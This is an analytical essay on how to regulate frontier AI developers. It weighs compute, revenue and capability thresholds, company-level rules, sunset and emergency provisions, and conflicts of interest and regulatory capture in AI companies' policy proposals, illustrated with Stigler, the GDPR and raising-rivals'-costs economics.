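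The government needs to know more if it is to stop companies from writing in generalities. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan negotiated in 2026, would let the Department of Commerce set a minimum quality for safety frameworks and model reports. Bullock considers this a large improvement on the state laws. The department would then need staff who could judge whether a well-written framework was also a good one.

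### What triggers a rule

Every kind of rule needs a test for whom it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. It describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to draw scrutiny and what officials can measure. Legislators would like to identify dangerous models, but they settle for identifying large computations or large companies.

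Revenue is the easiest quantity to check because companies already keep audited accounts. A revenue threshold also spares small companies the cost of compliance, which answers part of Sacks's complaint. But revenue is only loosely related to danger, so the threshold misses well-funded start-ups that earn little and can cover a growing business whose models are no riskier than before.

Measured capability is much closer to what people worry about. Possible measures include perplexity, which OpenAI suggested and which tracks how well a model predicts text, and tests of skill at hacking or biology. Besides the unreliability of the tests, Ball and Ramakrishnan point to an incentive problem. If finding a dangerous capability brings a company under a costly law, the company has a reason not to look for one, and the public currently depends on developers to do most of the looking. Dangerous traits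 may also appear during training, when they are hardest to assess.

The EU combines compute with capability. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the EU presumes a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the provider can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A definition relative to the most advanced models keeps pace with them. But it fits poorly with absolute dangers, since a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a better model comes out.

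### How compute thresholds age

Training compute became the usual trigger for regulation because developers decide roughly how much to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figure can be compared between companies. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, also accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a more capable model. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 article by Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind, makes these points. Google DeepMind has an obvious interest in where the thresholds are set.

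A fixed compute threshold gradually covers more models than intended. When the Biden administration chose 10²⁶ operations for a 2023 executive order, no model on the market had used that many. xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs three years from now would use 64 times as much compute as today's.

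The same threshold can also miss capable models, because developers have found other ways to improve them. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In Epoch AI's comparison, o1 at its highest setting scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on, scored 48%. Epoch AI estimates that the additional training used less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. The state laws do count later training, but they give every operation equal weight.

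The compute used for reasoning training was then growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. If reasoning training had started at a tenth of pre-training compute and kept growing at that pace, it would have caught up in about five months. What a given compute total indicated about a model could therefore change between the time legislators chose it as a threshold and the time the law took effect.

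Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, makes training compute even harder to count. Most rules count the compute used to train the small model but not the large one. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that the March 2026 amendments replaced that provision with California's wording. Compute is also a weak indicator of how well a developer used it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

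Other evidence, however, suggests that training compute still limits what a model can do. Ruiloba Portilla examined how far a model can make up for less training by using more computation when it answers. To match the science score of a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a model trained with 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) instead of about 111,000, or roughly 14 times as many, although the post's summary implies a factor of about 25. Returns diminished in every period of the data, and models with more training did better at any given budget.

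This is more reassuring about ordinary commercial use than about deliberate misuse. Paying fourteen times as much per answer is a serious burden for a company with millions of customers, but not for somebody who needs a single good answer about a pathogen. Ruiloba Portilla is also less confident about a second route, in which a developer spends heavily on answers to train the next model. The cost of running one standard set of tests has been falling about 73-fold a year, so such training material is quickly becoming cheap.

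Outsiders also have trouble checking how much compute a developer used. Ansari finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its test scores. In trials on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ranged from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, which left it unclear whether the model was above or below the American threshold.

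Even an honest developer would have to decide what to include in the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should cover a failed training run, the computation that generated artificial training data, or the work of an AI system that discovered a better design for its successor. The EU counts the computation used to generate artificial data, but the Biden order did not. States with almost identical rules could give different answers, and a developer close to the threshold would benefit from whichever answer kept it below.

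### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company as a whole instead. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue only about whom the law should cover and leave open how strict the duties should be, from publishing information to inspections like those at nuclear plants. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.

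The main argument is that companies change more slowly than their products. American regulators regulate drugs one product at a time, because development is slow and a finished drug doesn't change. They regulate banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a sound product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because a model in wide use needs constant monitoring and a flaw in one system can spread to others that the company builds or runs.

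Some dangers also lie outside any single model. A spy could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage the systems that watch for misbehaviour. A hundred small models working together may be as dangerous as one large one, even though each falls below the threshold. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* gives this argument some support. It reports that most of a developer's research computing goes on work other than the final run that a compute threshold measures.

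The approach also removes the need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and recombine their systems, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify which changes create one. A company-wide law could instead require reports at fixed intervals and whenever the developer makes a decision likely to produce a large gain in capability.

One objection is that a developer could split its spending between subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the ruse would be conspicuous in an industry with so few members. They say much less about dangerous capabilities spreading to companies well below the threshold, and admit that they have no very good answer. Spending is a better guide to which companies will encounter new dangers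 first than to who could cause harm with capabilities that already exist. This weakness matters most for biological weapons and hacking, where someone could do great harm with a cheap copy of last year's best model.

Legislators can mix the two. The state laws and Trahan's Frontier Act do this by combining a compute threshold for models with a financial threshold for developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a mix a sensible intermediate step.

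### Correcting a rule

If any threshold is partly a guess, the law needs a way to correct it. One way is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The draft Great American AI Act would use one to end its preemption of state laws on AI development after three years. Bullock worries that the preemption would stop the states, which have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, from passing stronger ones until about 2029, even if the dangers grew. An expiry date can also end a law that works. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was due to expire, and the same draft would have to renew it.

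Scheduled reviews are less drastic. California's law requires a yearly reassessment of its definitions but leaves any change to the legislature. The EU gives officials more power. The European Commission can amend the compute threshold without new legislation, provided neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments object. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend it.

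If-then triggers write a decision into law in advance. Legislators might require, for example, that a developer secure a model's weights to a higher standard if the model can carry out a specified cyberattack without help. This lets people who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive agree now on what to do when it does. But a trigger works only if someone detects the condition, so it has the same weaknesses as capability tests, including the developer's incentive not to find anything. Amodei describes a looser version when he writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and that stricter measures may then be necessary.

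Emergency powers cover dangers nobody foresaw. On 12 June 2026 the US government used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock objects that officials improvised with powers meant for other purposes and that Anthropic had no formal chance to contest the decision. He takes no position on whether the danger justified the order.

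### Discretion and its abuse

The Fable order shows why people hesitate to give officials more discretion. A government that can block a model for safety reasons can also block one because it dislikes the company. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. Even an honest agency may be compromised over time as its staff come to depend on the companies for information and later for jobs. If it can raise a threshold, it can use that power to exempt a company that would fall just below the new one. Amodei accepts part of this objection, since he would limit the power to block a model to the four dangers he names and add protections against political favouritism.

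The usual reply is that fixed text goes out of date. Legislators drafting SB 1047 in early 2024 could not have written a threshold that allowed for o1, and Epoch AI concludes that any compute-based rule must either cope with a large number of models or raise its threshold over time. Bullock adds a probably stronger argument, that without a statute the government still has discretion, as it showed in June, but nobody has specified the limits of that discretion. A law could require officials to give public reasons for their decisions, act only on listed dangers and defend their decisions on appeal.

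Such a law has to be specific about what officials may change. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) discusses two shifts in American law that limit agencies. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they expect Congress to speak clearly on questions of great economic or political importance. If legislators mainly fear capture, they can let an agency tighten a rule quickly but require a vote of the legislature to loosen it. If they mainly fear overreach, they can do the reverse.

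Officials need good information under all of these provisions. The less a form of rule requires a regulator to know, the more it generally relies on what the company knows. Disclosure and self-written plans require little expertise at the start, but the company then chooses what to measure and how to describe it. Liability seems to avoid the problem until a court has to use the developer's own files to reconstruct what went wrong. Prescriptive rules and prior approval leave the company less room, so they require the most knowledge, which an agency without its own experts will probably get by asking the companies. One proposal under consideration inside the US executive branch goes further and would have an industry body write rules with the force of law, under a supervising agency. An article in Lawfare acknowledges that capture by industry is one of the main objections to it. Companies contribute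 their knowledge to self-written plans after the law has passed, and to prescriptive rules while legislators are still drafting them. In both cases, they can select what they pass on.

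## Conflict of interest, sincerity and regulatory capture

A company can be selective in what it tells legislators without anyone at the company lying or even noticing. So asking whether Amodei or any other company leader is honest does not settle much. That question mixes several charges, and each needs different evidence.

### Having a stake

In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), which is about doctors and medical researchers, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is what the role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is something else the person wants, usually money, but sometimes promotion, recognition or a favour for a friend. The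 National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on this account, adds that most secondary interests are legitimate, but become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than ambition, though it may be no more corrupting.

On this account, whether someone has a conflict of interest depends on their situation. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict before she prescribes any of its drugs, and she still has one if every prescription turns out to be right. People in her position often reply that they would never let money sway them, or ask critics to judge their decisions instead. The National Academies answer that outsiders can rarely establish motives, that money can influence people without their knowing it, and that those who depend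 on a decision often cannot judge it until after the harm has happened. The last point applies especially to proposals for regulating frontier AI.

The definition needs some adjustment for a chief executive. In *Conflict of interest in government*, Fung and Thompson take the primary interest to be the public interest, which public officials have a duty to advance. A chief executive's job includes making the company succeed, so people expect some self-interested lobbying, such as a carmaker lobbying for roads. The conflict arises when a chief executive offers legislators a judgment on a public question as an expert they should trust, because the public's interest is supposed to come first in that role. Amodei, Altman and Sacks have all offered such judgments.

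Someone acts in bad faith if they argue for what they do not believe. A person is biased if their judgment actually leans one way, which can happen with no money at stake, for example after twenty years of worrying about a single problem. Rent-seeking is pursuing income through government favour instead of by making something people want. Regulatory capture is an outcome, and a company can seek rents for years without achieving it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats rent-seeking and capture as the same thing, but rightly adds that the process need not be corrupt.

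Rules against conflicts can also go too far. Fung and Thompson warn against discounting the harm a prohibition does. The Ash Center's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest* gives their example of an education economist whom the government barred from working on student-loan policy because she had a student loan. If Congress refused to hear from anyone with a financial stake in AI, it would exclude most of the people who have seen a frontier model before its release.

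### From Stigler to a stricter test

In 1971, the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Most later writing on regulatory capture starts from this article, although Stigler never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

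Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new competitors, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. He used the American quota on oil imports to show why companies often prefer the other three to cash. A subsidy would have attracted new refiners, who would have taken a share of it. The quota cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Voters put up with such arrangements because following and voting on every such question separately would take each of them far too much effort.

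Stigler also tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways much more on short journeys than on long ones. If railways had influenced the limits, states with shorter average rail journeys should have had stricter limits, and Stigler found that they tended to. Limits were also looser where farmers owned more trucks and where more of the roads were well surfaced. For four-wheeled trucks, these three factors together explained about half of the variation between states. But good roads can bear heavier trucks, so the limits probably helped protect roads as well as benefiting the railways.

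The largest companies in a politically favoured industry do not always benefit most. The smallest oil refineries, for example, received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received only 3.8%. Stigler concluded that small companies have more influence in politics than they have in the market. A captured AI law therefore need not favour the biggest laboratories, though a few dozen small refineries spread across many districts may have more political weight than a few AI start-ups in San Francisco.

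An essay in ProMarket, an online magazine about economics and politics, objects that the words "as a rule" claim far more than Stigler showed. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of Stigler's claim. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that some rules make people healthier or safer on balance but insists that they can still reduce competition. For instance, large drug companies cope far better than small ones with the cost of proving that a medicine works.

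Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object mainly to how Stigler and his followers inferred capture. Stigler told researchers to deduce a law's purpose from its effects by looking at who gained. But almost any law benefits someone, so researchers who look for winners will almost always find them. When large textile companies stopped asking for changes to a limit on cotton dust, the economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they now valued the limit as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American law would also explain why the companies stopped asking. They are also unconvinced by a famous letter of 1892, in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to keep the new railway commission because it could be made useful to the railways. The letter is evidence only of what one interested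 party expected of the commission, not of what the commission did.

Carpenter and Moss would require anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

1. *The public interest.* The accuser has to say what policy would have served the public, in terms specific enough that someone could prove them wrong.
2. *A shift.* Policy has to have moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted.
3. *Intent and action.* The industry has to have pushed for the shift knowingly, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

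They concede that requiring intent will miss some real cases of capture, but they think false alarms are much more common. They also distinguish weak from strong capture. Capture is weak when an industry has made a law worse but the public is still better off than with no law, and strong when the public would be better off if the law were repealed or replaced entirely. Critics who find any industry influence often demand repeal, which only strong capture would justify.

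By this test, Sacks is making a forecast when he calls Amodei's outline "regulatory capture", because no federal policy has shifted yet. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one could infer the public interest from statutes Congress has already enacted, but no such federal statute exists for frontier AI. Sacks may turn out to be right, but he needs an argument about what the rule would do to competitors, and Amodei's position at Anthropic is not such an argument.

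### What researchers have found in AI policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons to expect regulatory capture in AI: the technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies own most of the resources. Researchers have so far found a lot of evidence of influence but much less evidence of capture.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports on 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, held in January and February 2024, before any of the American frontier laws existed. The interviewees were two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, and people from ten think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations in the United States and Europe. None of them then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and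 asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss and what solutions they consider, came up in 15 interviews. Ordinary lobbying came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. The social or technical status of company figures and influence through the media each came up in 7.

These figures measure expert opinion, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. Still, the interviewees' main fear was the opposite of Sacks's. Most worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One of those three thought entry barriers irrelevant when a single training run costs billions. Another said that companies had no reason to want such barriers yet because they had not turned AI into a successful business, though Anthropic since has.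 Most interviewees did not think that anyone had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also noticed that some of the loudest accusations of capture came from companies and investors that benefited from making them, including Andreessen Horowitz.

The interviewees' worry about agenda-setting now looks perceptive. Some of them described Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments from 2023, as an attempt to show legislators what regulation should look like. The safety frameworks in the three state laws are similar documents. But calling that capture would require showing that the legislatures would otherwise have passed something better, and they might well have passed nothing.

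Later studies have more data but do not settle the matter. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts industry tactics into 27 types and finds 249 instances in 100 news articles. Its categories are very broad and include lobbying, exaggerating what a technology can do, and breaking existing law, none of which amounts to capture on Carpenter and Moss's test. The two people who labelled each article initially chose exactly the same tactics in only 21 of the 100, and resolved the rest by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The argument they found most often in support of industry's position was that regulation stifles innovation, which again suggests pressure for weaker rules.

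*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* looked for signs of regulatory capture in the written comments that anyone may send to a US agency considering a rule. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have cited many sources. In 2,664 comments on 40 AI proposals, businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except private individuals. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Businesses were also no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. The study therefore found little sign that comments alone give industry control, but companies with good access to legislators hardly need to cite sources in comments.

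### Is the alarm a corporate plot?

A stronger accusation is that the companies do not believe their own warnings. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), describes three versions. Companies supposedly talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract people from present harms, or to persuade governments that only a few large companies can be trusted with AI. Alexander considers all three clearly false and argues from three premises.

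**Experts without a company stake are just as worried.** Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, and to people who left AI companies to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

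This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the worry. Alexander goes a little beyond it when he says that company staff are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders, since he cites no figures comparing the two groups. Academics are not wholly independent, because many rely on companies for money and computing power. But if Wei and colleagues' interviewees were right about which way industry pushes, that dependence would more often make academics play down the danger. The premise shows only that the worry is widespread outside the companies, which does not make it correct. The third winner of the award, Yann LeCun, is not worried. He runs an AI company worth $3 billion, but that does not refute his view, just as Anthropic's value does not refute Amodei's.

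**The leaders were worried about AI before they had companies.** In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a 62-page debate about the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped to make them cooperate. Anthropic did not yet exist, so his stake in it cannot have produced his worry.

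The premise is weaker when applied to company leaders in general. Alexander himself retells a story from *The New Yorker* about Page Hedley, a policy adviser whom Amodei hired in 2017. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent an arms race. As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's November 2026 statement in favour of limits and may well have changed his mind in nine years, but we cannot cite an early record of concern as evidence of his sincerity, as we can for Amodei.

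**Warning that AI is dangerous would be a bad strategy for winning favourable regulation.** Companies that call their products potentially lethal invite stricter laws than they would like, and frighten customers and recruits. The warnings have also failed to win over the government that would have to grant the favours. Trump calls the danger a hoax, and the Fable order in June went against Anthropic. All of this counts heavily against the idea that the warnings were a scheme planned from the start.

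This third premise is the weakest, because a warning that would make a poor conspiracy can still help the business of a company that sincerely believes it. Analysts and former government evaluators described such benefits to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and both used the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who wanted a pause in development, to advertise their own caution. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models.

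### The diagnosis and the prescription

Karpf accepts nearly all of Alexander's first two premises, and thinks that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says. But he objects that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise them as soon as they become inconvenient. His main example is Amodei's proposal that the government require every developer to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. In 2024, one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described the same tactic, in which a large company gets its existing practice written into law so that it avoids new spending while its competitors have to catch up.

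Amodei's proposal does overlap with Anthropic's practice, but this is weak evidence of self-interest, because a company that sincerely thought a precaution necessary would also adopt it first and then recommend it to others. Karpf's claim that all the proposals benefit Anthropic is also too strong, since a slowdown that binds the leading company puts that company at some disadvantage. His criticism of what the proposals omit is stronger. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. A company leader who looks for remedies among the things his company does well is unlikely to start with that kind of enforcement.

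Alexander and Karpf can therefore both be right, because Alexander argues that frontier AI is dangerous and that the people who say so are sincere, while Karpf objects to a proposed remedy. Similarly, a patient can believe a surgeon who finds a tumour and still want a second opinion on whether to operate, since surgeons earn their living by operating and may sincerely overestimate its benefits.

Some people agree that frontier AI is dangerous but reject the regulation an AI company proposes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers even Anthropic's safety culture inadequate to the danger, but he judged the company's draft bill not clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who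 leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the draft put ideas Anthropic had already published into legislative language and left out some of what the company ultimately wants in law. Their disagreement does not depend on whether Amodei is sincere.

### When the author's stake matters

Rejecting a proposal because of who wrote it is a fallacy, known as a circumstantial ad hominem. If outside testing would catch dangerous models, it would do so no matter who suggested it. The subtitle of *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) comes close to this fallacy by urging readers to accept none of the AI companies' proposals. The article itself makes a better argument, which would be fair whoever had written the bill. Merchant objects that Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model only when it poses a foreseeable and imminent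 risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

Sacks's opponents can make the same mistake. A venture investor would profit from light regulation, but the fixed cost of an audit will be hard on a small company whoever points it out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* observes that AI also threatens the incomes of many outside the AI industry, including lawyers, media companies and universities, who might try to influence a regulator. It adds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

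A company's financial stake in a proposal matters when legislators have to take the company's word. Anyone can examine a published argument for testing. But if Anthropic reports that an unreleased model is too dangerous to sell, or that a test would cost very little, outsiders mostly cannot check, and they are right to give the report less weight than a disinterested one. The theory of advice addresses how much less. The stake also matters in close decisions, where honest experts could defend several answers and a small leaning is enough to determine which one they choose. Many choices in an AI law are close, such as whether to set a revenue threshold at $500 million or $100 million. Finally, knowing the stake helps legislators decide where to spend limited time. They should look hardest at the clauses that most affect the company's business, and ask which obvious alternatives the draft leaves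 out.

### A founder who would have proposed it anyway

Suppose the founder of an AI company believes that frontier models could kill millions of people. She proposes mandatory audits, which would be cheap for her company and expensive for its competitors. She would have proposed the same rule as a professor with no shares.

The founder has a conflict of interest because she has a private stake in a public question. She is not acting in bad faith, and her stake has not biased her, since by assumption it made no difference. It would also be odd to call her a rent-seeker, because she would have campaigned just as hard with nothing to gain. Economists sometimes describe coalitions of "bootleggers and Baptists", after the illegal alcohol sellers and the preachers who both wanted bars to close on Sundays. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compares AI safety advocates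 to the Baptists. This founder fits both roles, since she sincerely supports regulation and also stands to profit from it.

Whether her success would count as capture depends on the definition. If the audits serve the public well, neither Carpenter and Moss nor Wei and colleagues would call it capture, though someone using Stigler's method would look at who profited and draw the wrong conclusion about why the law exists. If the audits do more harm than good, her success would be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, which is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture, because she never knowingly pushed the law away from the public interest. Their definition is better for a historian who wants to assign blame, but Wei and colleagues' is more useful to a legislator, because a harmful law hurts the public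 just as much when the person who pushed for it was sincere.

In practice nobody can verify that she would have proposed the rule anyway, and she may not know herself. That claim is also easier to believe about a general idea than about a specific draft. Suppose one version of the audit law is worth 100 to the public, in some arbitrary unit, and another, which requires the tests her company already runs, is worth 90. As a professor she would have proposed the first, but as a founder she has seen her own tests work and knows little about the others, so she proposes the second and sincerely thinks it is the best available. She would have asked for audits anyway, and the public is much better off with her version than with no law, but a legislator would have to compare the two versions to find the 10 the public loses.

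## How strict rules can hurt a proposer's rivals

A strict rule can help the company that proposes it by costing competitors more, removing a cheaper product from the market, or making it harder for anyone to overtake the leader. These effects do not depend on the proposer's intentions, so a legislator can work out from a draft bill which companies would gain from it, even if they cannot judge a founder's sincerity.

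### Costs that do not grow with the company

Writing a safety framework takes roughly the same team of engineers and lawyers whether a developer has ten thousand customers or ten million. Economists call this kind of expense a fixed cost. If a law costs every developer it covers $20 million a year, a large company will spend a smaller share of its revenue on compliance than a small one.

| Yearly revenue | Share of revenue with no exemption | Share with a $500 million revenue threshold |
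|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $40 million | 50% | 0% |

The threshold, which the three state laws use, spares the smallest company but doesn't help the middle one, whose burden relative to revenue is still 83 times the largest company's. A proposal can therefore spare start-ups and still hold back the mid-sized companies closest to becoming serious competitors.

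A threshold also penalises a company for growing just past it. Suppose a developer keeps 10% of its revenue as profit before paying for compliance. With $490 million in revenue, it earns $49 million. With $510 million, it would earn $51 million but spend $20 million on compliance, leaving $31 million. Its revenue would have to reach $690 million before its profit returned to $49 million. Legislators could phase the duties in, or have an agency do the testing and charge each company a share of its revenue. A charge of 0.04% would raise $20 million from the largest company in the table but only $240,000 from the middle one.

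Comparing the burden with revenue can also make it look larger than it is. If the company with $40 million in revenue is spending $1 billion of its investors' money on a training run, $20 million adds 2% to the cost of the run.

David Sacks has made versions of this argument against Anthropic for more than a year. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. By April 2026 he accepted that Anthropic might have acted out of ideology. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media-monitoring project, quotes him as calling the result capture "regardless", because rules create moats that new entrants cannot cross. His later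 argument is stronger because it does not depend on Anthropic's motives.

His objection to Amodei's November essay also concerns the number of products. He contrasts labs that sell a single model family with, in words quoted by VandeHei and Allen, the "long tail of small custom models". If each model needs its own test, a company with more models pays more. Suppose a test costs $500,000. A large lab with four models would pay $2 million. A small company that charges 40 clients $1 million each for a customised model would pay $20 million, or half its revenue.

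The usual reply is that a law can exempt small companies. Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones. He pointed out that SB 53 has a $500 million threshold and that Anthropic had objected to the lower one in SB 1047. He also said that the federal testing Anthropic supports would be more rigorous for frontier models than for others. He overstated slightly when he said that SB 53 completely exempts companies below the threshold, because a smaller developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations still has some duties. But hardly any of the custom models Sacks describes would take that much computation to train. Such a law could still cover them if it counted the original model's training towards every customised copy, so a careful draft would say who is responsible for a copy.

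Exemptions reduce a rule's protection along with its cost. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those people can download and strip of safeguards. A legislator who accepts Sacks's objection in full gives up regulating those models in advance.

In August 2026 Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive while its small companies disappear, as Sacks predicts they will.

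### What happened after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018, provides evidence on this prediction. It made handling personal data more expensive and legally riskier. Most websites rely on outside vendors for services such as advertising and audience measurement, and many of those vendors use personal data.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, gave two reasons why such a law could favour large vendors: they have more resources for compliance, and websites that have to cut vendors may keep the large ones because their products are better. The published study tracked which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the law took effect. One week after it took effect, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest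 ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%.

The study measured concentration by summing the squares of the vendors' market shares. For example, two vendors with 60% and 40% of a market score 0.52, and if their shares move to 70% and 30%, the score rises about 12%, to 0.58. Most of the increase the study found came from vendors that use personal data, and the relative shares of companies owned by Google and Facebook grew.

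Both effects had largely disappeared by the end of 2018, although they lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. The study is therefore good evidence that a strict rule can help the largest companies quickly, but weaker evidence that the advantage lasts. AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* suggested that website owners' nervousness could preview the effects of stricter enforcement. The GDPR was also meant to reduce the sharing of personal data, so some of the lost business was an intended result of the law.

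The websites' behaviour points to a weakness in Amodei's reply. Customers chose to drop the small vendors, probably in part because they did not want to answer for a supplier they could not check. A bank choosing an AI system might for the same reason prefer a developer whose models had passed a government test. An exemption would spare a small developer the cost of the test but leave it without a result to show the bank.

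### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose two companies each sell 100 units at $10, and each unit costs the first company $6 and the second $8. A new rule adds $1 to the first company's unit cost and $3 to the second's, and the market price rises by $2. If both still sell 100 units, the first company's profit rises from $400 to $500, while the second's falls from $200 to $100.

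The first company now earns 5 per unit instead of 4, so its profit rises from 400 to 500. Its rival earns 1 per unit instead of 2, so its profit falls from 200 to 100. Customers pay 400 more for the same 200 units. In total, the companies and their customers are 400 worse off, which is the amount the two companies spend on compliance. The rule is still worth having if it prevents more than 400 of harm. The first company's extra 100 in profit is a reason to check the estimate of prevented harm carefully, but it doesn't change that estimate.

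The first company would gain even if the higher price reduced its sales by up to a fifth. But if the price rises by less than 1, the company loses money on every unit and can gain only by taking customers from its rival.

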